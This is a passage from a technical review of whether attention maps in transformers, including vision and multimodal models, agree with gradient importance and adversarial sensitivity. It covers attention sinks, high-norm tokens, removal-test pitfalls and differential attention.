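A coefficient of 0.37 means that attention and the gradient put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order. At 0.65, they agree on about five sixths. Attention was therefore only weakly related to importance in the recurrent models. The correlation was statistically significant in nearly every film review, mostly because the reviews are long.

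The gap between the encoders follows from where attention enters the gradient. Let $h_t$ be the encoder's vector for word $t$, $\alpha_t$ its attention score and $w$ the output weights. With the averaging encoder, and leaving out bias terms, the gradient measure is proportional to

$$\alpha_t\,\lvert w\cdot h_t\rvert .$$

Attention would rank the words perfectly if every $w \cdot h_t$ had the same size, and it makes mistakes only because some words contribute more than others. With the recurrent encoder, changing word $t$ also changes the vectors at other positions. Write $x_t$ for the strength with which word $t$ enters the model. The measure is then proportional to

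$$\Big\lvert \sum_s \alpha_s\, w\cdot \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \Big\rvert ,$$

which involves the attention scores on every word. A word with little attention of its own can matter a great deal if it affects the vector of a word with a lot.

The gap probably comes from mixing in the encoder, as Jain and Wallace suggest. It can't come from the attention path, which they left out for both encoders. A vision transformer mixes information between patches in every layer, so its later layers resemble the recurrent case, but attention in the first layer acts on patches that have not yet been mixed.

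Jain and Wallace point out that a text contains many irrelevant words, whose arbitrary order could lower Kendall's coefficient even if attention was highest on the few important ones. This noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects. But on all datasets except one, which consisted of sentence pairs, those two measures agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention, by an average of 0.2 or more.

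The gradient measure also covers only one direction of change, making the word's existing vector stronger or weaker, whereas an image attacker can choose the direction of change for every pixel. In the averaging encoder, the full gradient at a word's vector is $\alpha_t$ times a vector that varies only with which of the encoder's units are active. The size of this gradient may therefore follow attention more closely than Jain and Wallace's measure does, so their coefficients could understate how well attention tracks adversarial sensitivity in such a model.

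### Which test survived the reply

In a second kind of test, Jain and Wallace changed the attention scores and left the rest of the model alone. Shuffling the scores often had little effect on the output. For each text, they then searched for scores that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found scores that differed by nearly the maximum possible amount. They argued that if two very different sets of scores give the same prediction, neither can explain it.

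Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, dispute this second test. They argue that a model learns its attention parameters together with its other parameters, so replacing the scores by hand produces a combination that no trained model would use. Searching for new scores separately for each text also allows so much freedom that success is unsurprising, and finding another possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong.

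To make the test fairer, they trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention. On film reviews, one such model was as accurate as the original, although its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. A properly trained model could therefore have very different attention, but the differences were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

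The alternative attention was also less useful when Wiegreffe and Pinter used fixed attention scores to weight the words in a simple classifier that couldn't see context. On film reviews, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.905 with the original model's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative attention. Trained attention therefore carries information about which words matter.

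"Attention is not not Explanation" finds the correlation experiments in "Attention is not Explanation" convincing and does not challenge them. These experiments, which compare attention with gradients and with the effect of removing inputs, are also the ones relevant to adversarial sensitivity. An attacker can change attention scores only by changing the pixels, so it matters little whether different scores would have given the same prediction.

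One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls does qualify the correlations. They retrained the models with attention fixed at equal weights, which barely reduced accuracy on some datasets. On the newsgroup posts, which had the lowest correlations, F1 fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention may be a poor measure of importance when a model performs almost as well with equal weights. But F1 fell even less on a dataset of news stories, from 0.964 to 0.960, and the correlations between attention and the gradient there were ordinary, between 0.35 and 0.42.

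### High cosine similarity without agreement

Ye, He and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism*, made a similar comparison in convolutional image classifiers. They used squeeze-and-excitation modules, which assign a weight to each feature channel. A channel is a grid that records where one learned feature, such as a texture, appears in the image. They compared these weights with two gradient-based measures of each feature's importance on 10,000 test images. For most images, Kendall's coefficient was about 0.05 but the cosine similarity was above 0.7.

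The first number suggests almost no relationship and the second a fairly strong one, yet they are compatible. Cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i a_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i b_i^2\right)}} .$$

Unlike Pearson's coefficient, cosine similarity doesn't subtract the averages first. If all the numbers are positive, every term in the numerator is positive, and the result can be high even when the two lists are unrelated. Suppose four features have attention weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and importances 2, 4, 1 and 3. Three of the six pairs of features are in the same order in both lists and three are not, so Kendall's coefficient is 0. Pearson's is also 0, but the cosine similarity is 25/30, or 0.83.

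The general relationship depends on how uneven the lists are. Let $c_a$ and $c_b$ be the standard deviation of each list divided by its mean, and $r$ the Pearson coefficient. Then

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{1 + r\,c_a c_b}{\sqrt{(1+c_a^2)(1+c_b^2)}} .$$

Two uncorrelated lists have a cosine similarity of 0.70 if each has a standard deviation equal to 65% of its mean. The value that Ye and colleagues found is therefore not evidence of a relationship by itself, and they were right to call the consistency weak.

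The baseline is lower for maps with a few bright spots. If each map's standard deviation is three times its mean, uncorrelated maps have a cosine similarity of only 0.10, and maps with a Pearson correlation of 0.6 have a cosine similarity of 0.64. A cosine similarity of 0.64 between two such maps would indicate a much closer relationship than 0.8 between two nearly flat maps. Comparing a reported similarity with its value after shuffling one of the maps would remove this ambiguity.

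Kendall's coefficient is also on a different scale from Pearson's. For two normally distributed quantities, a Kendall value of $\tau$ corresponds to a Pearson value of $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so the 0.37 for film reviews would correspond to about 0.55, and the 0.65 for the averaging encoder to about 0.85. This is only a rough guide because attention scores are far from normally distributed, but it shows why a Kendall value from one study can be much lower than a Pearson value from another even if the relationship is equally close.

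The near-zero rank correlation in Ye and colleagues' experiment also does not concern image regions, because each attention weight applies to a whole channel and so affects a feature everywhere in the image. Their study shows that one kind of attention weight is a poor guide to which features matter, but it does not show that a transformer's attention scores are a poor guide to which patches matter.

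### A faithfulness score for vision transformers

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, tested maps that score image pixels in ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. They sorted the pixels by score, divided them into groups of equal size, and replaced one group at a time with the image's average value. They recorded how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. The other groups stayed intact each time, so the effects didn't accumulate.

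Their measure, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, compares the groups in pairs. Let $s_i$ be the total map score of group $i$, with the groups in descending order, and $d_i$ the fall in confidence when that group is replaced. Then

$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} (s_i - s_j)} ,$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is $1$ if $d_i \ge d_j$ and $-1$ otherwise. The coefficient resembles Kendall's, except that a pair counts for more if the map gives the two groups very different scores. Here is an example with three groups and invented numbers:

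| Group | Map score | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.10 |

Groups 1 and 2 are in the right order, which adds 3, and so are groups 1 and 3, which adds 5. Group 2 has a higher map score than group 3 but a smaller effect, which subtracts 2. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6, while Kendall's would be 0.33. If replacing group 1 had lowered confidence by only 0.11, the result would still be 0.6, because only the order of the falls in confidence matters. When one group holds most of the attention, the pairs that include it carry most of the weight, so SaCo mainly measures whether that group has the largest effect.

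Random maps scored close to zero. The ImageNet averages over the three models were:

| Map | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Attention with gradients, last layer | – | 0.38 | – |
| Attention with gradients, all layers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

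With ten groups, a score of 0.18 means that raw attention was right in about 59% of the weighted comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The best map in the table was right in 73%. Adding gradients roughly doubled the score of last-layer attention, combining layers raised it by a third, and doing both gave the best result. Raw attention is therefore better than guessing at identifying what the model relies on, but most of the information in the best map does not come from raw attention.

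The scores also depend on the number of groups. Smaller groups have smaller effects and more similar map scores, so their order is probably harder to predict. Raw attention slightly outperformed Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, when there were ten groups, but raw attention did worse when there were twenty. A ranking of methods this close together is weak evidence that one is better than another.

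In later removal tests, rollout also did better than random maps but worse than maps that explain a particular class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) blanked all 196 patches one at a time, once starting with the highest-ranked patch and once with the lowest, and subtracted the areas under the two curves. A random ranking would give a difference of about zero. Rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet, against 0.34 to 0.38 for three class-specific methods. It fell much further behind on images with two classes of object, scoring 0.15 against 0.40 to 0.46 on one dataset and 0.18 against 0.40 to 0.44 on another.

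*Saliency-R1* (2026) compared its proposed method with raw attention and rollout in removal tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a multimodal model. The proposed method matched or outperformed both on three image datasets, with 1,000 images from each.

### Why gradients improve an attention map

If we treat the attention scores in the one-head model as free variables, the derivative of the output with respect to $\alpha_t$ is the token's contribution, $w \cdot v_t$. Multiplying it by the score gives the weighted contribution. The gradient therefore shows how much the token's content matters for this output and in which direction, which the attention score leaves out.

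Using gradients also makes the map depend on the class being explained. A vision transformer calculates its attention scores before it scores the classes, so a map of attention alone is the same for every class. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) measured this effect in text classifiers by comparing how each method ranked the words for different classes. Raw attention and rollout had Kendall coefficients near 1, meaning the rankings were almost identical, while several methods that used gradients of the attention scores had coefficients below 0.05.

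An attack also depends on which output it targets. Pushing a classifier from "dog" to "cat" involves a different loss and different gradients from pushing it from "dog" to "lorry", so the most sensitive regions can differ. A raw attention map would highlight the same regions for both attacks.

Class information may account for much of the benefit of adding gradients. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared maps for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They removed patches in the order each map ranked them and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Random removal scored 0.512, last-layer attention 0.407 and rollout 0.413. Rollout weighted by gradients scored 0.336, but averaging its maps over the three classes raised the score to 0.409, close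 to plain rollout's.

Poolpol and colleagues draw the same conclusion, but their comparison changed two things at once. The averaged maps also used the absolute values of the gradients, whereas the class-specific maps kept only positive ones.

### Explanation methods disagree with one another

Low agreement with gradients is evidence against attention only if gradients are a good standard. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) challenged that assumption by comparing attention with five established methods for scoring words, and the methods with one another. The comparison used DistilBERT, a small transformer, and a recurrent network like Jain and Wallace's. These are the average Kendall coefficients on film reviews for attention and three of the methods. "Attention" means rollout in DistilBERT and raw attention in the recurrent network.

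| Methods compared | DistilBERT | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.73 |

DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. In the recurrent network, the three other methods agreed well with each other but less well with attention, which supports Jain and Wallace. In the transformer, no two methods agreed well, but attention agreed with each of the others at least slightly better than they agreed with each other. Rejecting attention in the transformer for its low correlations would therefore mean rejecting the other methods too.

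Neely and colleagues add that similar heatmaps can have uncorrelated rankings. In one sentence from a film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average Kendall coefficient between them was 0.01 because they ordered the other words differently. Neely and colleagues also doubt that a prediction has a single correct explanation. They argue that without an external ground truth, a rank correlation only shows whether two rankings are alike, and they recommend that researchers stop using it to judge attention.

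The objection is much weaker for adversarial sensitivity, which can be measured independently. For a given image, loss and perturbation budget, researchers can perturb each region and measure how much the loss changes. If attention ranks the regions differently from these measurements, its ranking of their sensitivity is wrong, even if the LIME and Integrated Gradients rankings are wrong too. This holds whether or not attention explains the prediction in some broader sense.

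Gradient saliency is one of many ways to explain a model's output, but for a very small L-infinity budget, the sum of the absolute loss gradients over a region also measures that region's sensitivity, to first order. Low agreement between attention and that sum would therefore be evidence against attention as a predictor of sensitivity at small budgets, while low agreement with LIME would not. The first-order approximation is no longer reliable at large budgets, which fits Fu and colleagues' finding that saliency was no better than chance at choosing a patch to rewrite completely.

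The objection still partly holds. An attack gives only a lower bound on how far the loss can rise, since a better attack might find a larger increase. Lovisotto and colleagues obtained much lower accuracy on ViT-B by changing the attack's loss while keeping the altered area the same. If an attack comes closer to the largest possible increase in some regions than in others, that difference will look like a difference in sensitivity.

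Gradient maps can also change a lot when the image changes slightly. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested how much slight perturbations of the input changed 13 kinds of map. On ViT-B/16, their measure of instability was 0.09 for attention rollout and 2.69 for gradient saliency. A stable map can't track such large changes in the gradient, so attention may agree better with sensitivity averaged over slightly perturbed versions of the image than with the gradient at a single point.

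### How removal tests mislead

Removal tests have an external answer as well, but, as in Jia and colleagues' test on wafer images, it depends heavily on what replaces the removed content. Poolpol and colleagues repeated their test with four kinds of replacement. Black and white were values far outside the range of the scans. The third was the darkest value in each image, and attention masking prevents the model from attending to the removed patches at all. The areas under the confidence curves, where lower is better, were:

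| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM weights a layer's features by the gradient of the class score, and HiResCAM is a variant. With attention masking, both clearly outperformed random removal, but with black patches, all the scores were nearly equal and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random.

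The random row is the informative one, because the two best methods had similar scores with every replacement, while random removal did far more damage with black patches than with masking. Its score of 0.355 with black patches is close to one third, roughly what a three-class model would get without any information about the image. Black patches removed content and also added content that the model had never seen. They apparently ruined the prediction wherever they were placed, which left little for a good map to improve on.

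Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it takes the patch out of the calculation without adding anything. Their evidence comes from one model with 57% accuracy, tested on 116 scans, so their ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere. But results probably depend on the choice of replacement in other models too. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ranked explanation methods for a vision transformer using nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, and found that deletion scores depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Insertion scores, which come from adding pixels back to an empty image, were only slightly more stable. Wu and colleagues' coefficient relies on a single replacement, the image's average value, so their scores could change with a different one.

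Removing pixels cumulatively can hide whether a map ranked the later pixels correctly. In an example from Wu and colleagues, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9 for all three maps compared, one of which was random. Removing the rest changed almost nothing. Across their experiments, standard cumulative measures sometimes rated random maps above established methods. The results also depended on the order of removal. Integrated Gradients did best on three measures that removed the highest-ranked pixels first and worst on one that removed the lowest-ranked first.

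Some models react too little to removal for the test to work. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 methods on ten architectures using faithfulness correlation, which masks random sets of pixels and correlates each set's total map score with the change in the output. The results were indistinguishable from noise for every combination of model and method. *HiLRP* attributes this to the robustness of modern vision transformers to masking, since hiding an important region often leaves the prediction unchanged. The small size of the masks may also contribute. In the related benchmark of 13 methods, each mask covered 224 features of a 224 by 224 image, and the researchers limit their conclusion about faithfulness correlation to that setting.

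We can infer little about attention from a near-zero correlation in such a test, or about adversarial sensitivity from a small removal effect. In Gu and colleagues' tests, DeiT-small tolerated natural corruption of many patches but not optimised changes to a few.

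## Image tokens with high attention and little effect

Some of the image tokens that receive the most attention in a multimodal model are unrelated to the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues plotted the image tokens that individual words attended to in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Words attended to the objects they named, but they also gave high attention scores to a few unrelated tokens, which were in the same places whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Kang and colleagues call these tokens visual attention sinks, after the sinks in language models, where the first token of a text or a full stop often receives high attention despite carrying little meaning.

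Attention sinks could weaken any link between attention and sensitivity to adversarial perturbation. How much they could weaken it depends on whether "little effect" refers to deleting a sink or to changing it.

### Large activations in fixed dimensions

Kang and colleagues identify sinks without looking at attention. At each layer a token is a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the token that marks the beginning of the text, two of these numbers, at positions 1415 and 2533, are enormous. Image sinks have the same two spikes, while image tokens relevant to the question don't. For a token $x$ with $D$ numbers, the test is

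$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k} x_k^2}} ,$$

and a token counts as a sink if $\phi(x)$ is at least 20. The largest possible value is $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. At the threshold, a single number accounts for about a tenth of the vector's squared length. The positions differ between models (458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B) and come from the language model that each multimodal model was built on.

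The sinks appear in the second layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and persist to the last. They are in the background more often than image tokens overall. On Pascal VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects, 90.5% of sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all image tokens. A sink was therefore about half as likely as an average token to lie on an object. On MS-COCO, the shares were 93.7% and 90.5%.

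*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) adds that these tokens are nearly the same in every image, so they can't carry much information about any particular one. Their similarity across images was already above 0.95 when they entered the language model, before they received unusually high attention.

### Removing sinks and removing other tokens

To test whether sinks matter, Kang and colleagues blocked LLaVA-1.5-7B's text tokens from attending to them and asked the model yes-or-no questions about which objects were in an image. Performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it considerably, though the paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart. They also measured how much each image token added to the text tokens by multiplying its attention score by the length of its transformed content. Sinks added much less than the average image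 token.

*VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that image sinks have little effect because their value vectors are much smaller than those of other image tokens. In one example, the image sinks held 5.3% of the attention, and removing them raised the share held by sinks in the text prompt by 5.1 percentage points. After a removal, softmax raises all the remaining scores by the same factor, here only 1.06, so it would produce this gain if the text sinks already held about 90% of the attention. The scores of the tokens with real content therefore hardly changed.

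They also blocked attention from text to image in different layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. In some tests, they instead moved all the attention on the image to a single token.

| Change | Layers 1–2 | Layers 9–15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Block the tenth of image tokens with the most attention | 62.0 | 54.1 |
| Block the tenth with the least attention | – | 61.9 |
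| Block all image tokens | 57.4 | 51.7 |
| Move all image attention to one token | 62.0 | 49.4 |

In the first two layers, accuracy depended on having some image token to attend to, but not on which one. In layers 9 to 15, the tokens with the most attention were important. An attention map from the middle layers therefore mixes sinks with tokens that the answer depends on. In a map from the first two layers, a token's brightness gives almost no indication of whether the answer depends on it.

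Including the values improves the middle-layer ranking. When Fan and colleagues kept only the ten image tokens with the most attention from the last text token in layer 16, the model scored 25.4 on MM-Vet, a benchmark with longer answers. When they instead kept the ten or so tokens that most changed the attention layer's output when blocked, it scored 31.9, about the same as the intact model's 31.2. On GQA the gap was only one point, 60.3 against 61.3.

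Their results also make the random control in *See What You Are Told* hard to explain. Blocking half of the 576 image tokens in the early layers lowered the average score over four benchmarks and two models by at most 0.2 points. In the middle layers, keeping only the top 5% lowered the average from 72.6 to 71.3. Blocking a few random tokens should then do little harm, yet Kang and colleagues saw a large drop. They note that they drew new random tokens at every layer, whereas the sinks stayed largely the same, and that forcing scores to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. There is strong evidence that sinks contribute little, but weaker evidence that a typical image token contributes much more.

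Blocking attention to an image token can also miss its indirect effects. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, distinguish lazy blocking, which cuts only the link from the word being generated, from total blocking, which cuts the links from all later tokens. With lazy blocking, an intermediate token can still pick up image content in an early layer and pass it on. The test on sinks fell between the two because it blocked attention to the sinks from every text token but not from other image tokens.

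Gupta and colleagues blocked the entire image to test whether attention to it has a causal role. They asked four models to name a fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit. Blocking the image at such peaks severely damaged the answers, which became likely guesses or denials that there was any visual content, though some stronger models recovered later in the response. High attention to the image therefore had a large effect at points where the response required visual information. Because the experiment didn't block regions separately, it doesn't show which ones matter most.

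Attention on sinks can still help the model. A sink with a tiny value vector lets a head add almost nothing when it has no useful information to add. Kang and colleagues moved 60% of the attention on sinks to other image tokens. In heads that mostly attended to relevant parts of the image, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84.8% to 85.9%. When they did it in every head, the model scored zero. They also moved attention from text sinks, so the collapse can't be attributed to image sinks alone. But it suggests that an attack could do a lot of damage by moving attention away from sinks, even if deleting the image sinks does none.

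### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers have similar tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab et al., 2023) reports isolated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, a family of models trained without labels. The tokens at these spots had a norm (vector length) about ten times that of the others. In the largest model, they made up 2.4% of all tokens and emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

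To find out what these tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could recover a normal token's position in the image 41.7% of the time, but a high-norm token's position only 22.8% of the time. High-norm tokens were better for recognising the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, one randomly chosen high-norm token gave 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for one normal token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store information about the entire image.

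They then added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch. After training with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother, with classification accuracy about the same or slightly better. *DINOv3* (2025) describes the same outliers in a model with 7 billion parameters, again in the sky and other empty areas, and the same remedy. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a small set of neurons and moves them to an extra token outside the image in an already trained model, without retraining. If high attention on a patch can be moved off the image without harming the model, we can infer little from it about the pixels in that patch.

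Unlike the sinks in a language model, these tokens hold a lot of information. Deleting one in a late layer could remove content gathered from all over the image, while changing the pixels of its own patch might have little effect, because the token retains little of that patch's original content.

High attention and high norm don't always coincide, either. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on more models and found bright spots in DINOv2-L's attention maps where token norms were ordinary. They also found high-norm tokens in small models such as OpenCLIP-B, which Darcet and colleagues' results on DINOv2 sizes would not have predicted. High-norm tokens played different roles in Swin and PVT, which process the image at several scales. A norm threshold that works on one vision transformer may therefore miss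 the sinks in another.

According to *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, the language model in a multimodal model largely ignores the tokens that were sinks in the vision encoder and develops its own sinks. Using registers to clean up the encoder's attention map therefore wouldn't necessarily remove the sinks from the cross-modal map.

### Is a sink's gradient small too?

An attention sink contributes little to the output because its value vector is tiny, but the tiny vector doesn't shrink the gradient through the value path, which depends on the attention score and the value matrix.

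In a small example, each token is two numbers, and the value matrix multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 1. A sink at (1, 0) then has the value vector (0.01, 0). If its attention score is 0.4, it adds only 0.004 to the head's output. Raising its second number by 0.1 makes the value vector (0.01, 0.1) and changes the output by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, ten times the sink's original contribution. The same change to a token with an attention score of 0.04 would alter the output by 0.004. By this calculation, deleting a sink barely affects the output, but perturbing it affects the output more than perturbing a token that receives less attention.

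However, the calculation leaves out the normalisation before each attention layer, which divides a token by the root mean square of its numbers. If $h$ is the token and $\delta$ a small change at right angles to it, the normalised token changes by

$$\frac{\delta}{\mathrm{rms}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{D}\textstyle\sum_k h_k^2} .$$

A change along $h$ itself has no effect, and a token ten times as large as the others responds a tenth as much to a change of a given size. Along the value path, sensitivity is roughly proportional to $\alpha/\mathrm{rms}(h)$, the attention score divided by the token's size. A sink with ten times the attention of an ordinary token would be about as sensitive as that token if it were also ten times as large, and a tenth as sensitive if it were a hundred times as large. This is an inference from the formulas, and it covers only a single layer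 and a small change.

Measurements on text models support the premises of this explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, followed the large activations through Llama 2 7B, the model from which LLaVA-1.5-7B's language model descends. The activations appear in layer 2 of 32, and layer 31 cancels them. In between, normalisation turns every token that has them into nearly the same vector, whatever else the token contained. Fan and colleagues found that LLaVA uses the image in roughly layers 9 to 15, well inside this range. A small change to an image sink would then barely alter the information that text tokens get from the image.

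Sinks may lose this protection under a large perturbation. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the spike grows with the square of the token's alignment with one particular direction. Reducing the spike a hundredfold would require reducing the alignment tenfold, so a small perturbation would usually leave the sink intact. A perturbation large enough to remove the spike would turn the sink into an ordinary token with a different key and value. If image sinks form in the same way, their sensitivity would be low at a small perturbation budget and could rise sharply at a large one.

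The most direct evidence comes from *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026), which measured loss gradients at the first token of a text, the usual sink. The study tested four pretrained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and several that the researchers trained themselves. At the normalised input to the attention layer, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value path, although the sink's value vector was unusually small. We would expect this from the two-number example.

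They also measured how the gradient changed as it passed back through the normalisation. The larger the token, the more its gradient shrank, and in most layers the attention step then hardly changed the size of the total gradient at the sink. Chen and colleagues argue that the large activations develop during training because they limit this gradient. To test this, they trained models with a modification that weakens the gradient through small value vectors. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the ratio of the first token's gradient to the average fell from about 40 to 5.6. The sink remained, but its large activations shrank considerably.

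These numbers don't carry over directly to attacks on images. Chen and colleagues added up the gradients from 512 texts before measuring their size, whereas an attacker works with the gradient for one image. If the sink's gradients all point the same way and the other tokens' gradients point in random directions, adding them inflates the ratio of the sink's gradient to the others by a factor of up to $\sqrt{512}$, or about 23. The sink they measured was also the first token of the text, which no pixel affects, and they left multimodal models to later work. Their results do show that a small contribution isn't evidence of a small gradient, and that the gradient's size depends on whether one measures it before or after normalisation.

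### Hiding a region by suppressing both factors

If the information a region passes on depends on attention times value, an attack that lowers both should hide the region. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) tested this as a way to protect privacy, altering images so that a multimodal model would overlook one object but describe the rest correctly. The attack reduced the attention from all tokens to the object's patches in the vision encoder's early layers, and the size of those patches' value vectors.

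The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models had originally detected the object. Across LLaVA, InstructBLIP and BLIP-2, the attack reduced detection of the hidden objects by up to 98%, while the models' descriptions of the altered images stayed similar to their descriptions of the originals. These results fit the account of sinks.

It is weaker evidence about which regions are sensitive. The main experiments set no limit on the perturbation, and the attack could also change pixels outside the object. In LLaVA, the encoder also passes the object's tokens to the language model, including any content their residual connections preserved. The attack must therefore have changed that content too, because otherwise the language model could still have used it.

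### How a few sinks can reverse a correlation

Even if sinks are no more sensitive than other background tokens, they can ruin the correlation between a region's attention and its sensitivity. The table shows an invented example, in arbitrary units, with five regions of ten patches each. Without sinks, regional attention follows the loss change fairly well. If one patch in region A, a stretch of sky, becomes a sink and receives 80 extra units of attention, the region's mean rises by 8. In the last column, a patch in region B also becomes a sink.

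| Region | Loss change | Attention, no sinks | Attention, one sink | Attention, two sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (sky) | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| B (grass) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pearson's coefficient | | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.81 |
| Spearman's coefficient | | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.70 |

The model's sensitivity is the same in every column, but one sink among fifty patches removes the linear correlation between attention and sensitivity, and two reverse it. Using rank correlation softens the effect of the first sink but not of the second.

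Excluding the two sinks before averaging would restore the original order and a correlation close to 0.8. Researchers have to choose which tokens to exclude using a criterion other than high attention, or the analysis would also discard tokens that attention correctly marks as important. The test for large activations offers such a criterion in models where researchers know which dimensions to check. Another option is to remove whatever gets high attention under every prompt. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* divides by the map for a generic request. Gupta and colleagues subtract each part's average attention, after finding that the first token of the sequence took about 0.3 of the total in one example. Both methods could also lower the attention on an object that is relevant to every prompt.

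Kwak and colleagues average attention over the words of a caption, which doesn't remove the sinks because every word attends to them. Their maps from layers 17 and 29 still correlated well with sensitivity, so sinks can't have dominated those maps. The weaker correlation at layer 4 would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that the same tokens get the most attention in early layers for every question. But Fan and colleagues also found such tokens in the deep layers of LLaVA, so if they weakened the correlation at layer 4, they should weaken it in deep layers too. Recomputing the correlation at each layer without the sinks would show how much of the difference between layers they cause.

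## Models whose attention is built or trained differently

Most of the models in these experiments use one softmax per attention head and were trained on unperturbed images. Differential attention changes how the model calculates attention scores, and adversarial training changes the training images. Either change could strengthen or break the link between attention and sensitivity.

### Subtracting one attention map from another

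In differential attention, each head has two sets of queries and keys, and so two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, but only one set of values $V$. The head subtracts the second map from the first before weighting the values:

$$(A_1 - \lambda A_2)\,V .$$

The number $\lambda$ usually starts at 0.8 and can change during training. The idea comes from noise cancellation. Irrelevant content that appears in both maps should cancel, leaving the relevant content that only the first map emphasises.

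Unlike ordinary attention scores, the net scores can be negative, and they don't sum to 1 across a row. Each row of the two original maps sums to 1, so with $\lambda = 0.8$ a row of net scores sums to 0.2. *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions* (Kong, Jang and Kwak, 2025) attributes part of the design's success to negative attention. A net score near zero can mean either that both maps give the patch low scores or that both give it high scores that cancel.

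The gradient differs greatly between those two cases. Let $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ be the scores of patch $t$ in the two maps. Repeating the derivation for one head with a fixed query gives

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = (\alpha_t - \lambda\beta_t)\,W_v^\top w + \alpha_t\,(w\cdot v_t - f_1)\,c_1 - \lambda\beta_t\,(w\cdot v_t - f_2)\,c_2 ,$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the outputs that each map would produce alone, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are their key factors. The value path, in the first term, follows the net score and vanishes when the maps cancel. The attention path depends on the two original scores, so it can remain large.

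In an example with two patches, $\lambda = 0.8$ and a value factor of 1, patch A contributes 2 and patch B contributes 1. The key factors are both 1 when the maps respond alike, but they are 1 and −1 when the maps respond in opposite ways.

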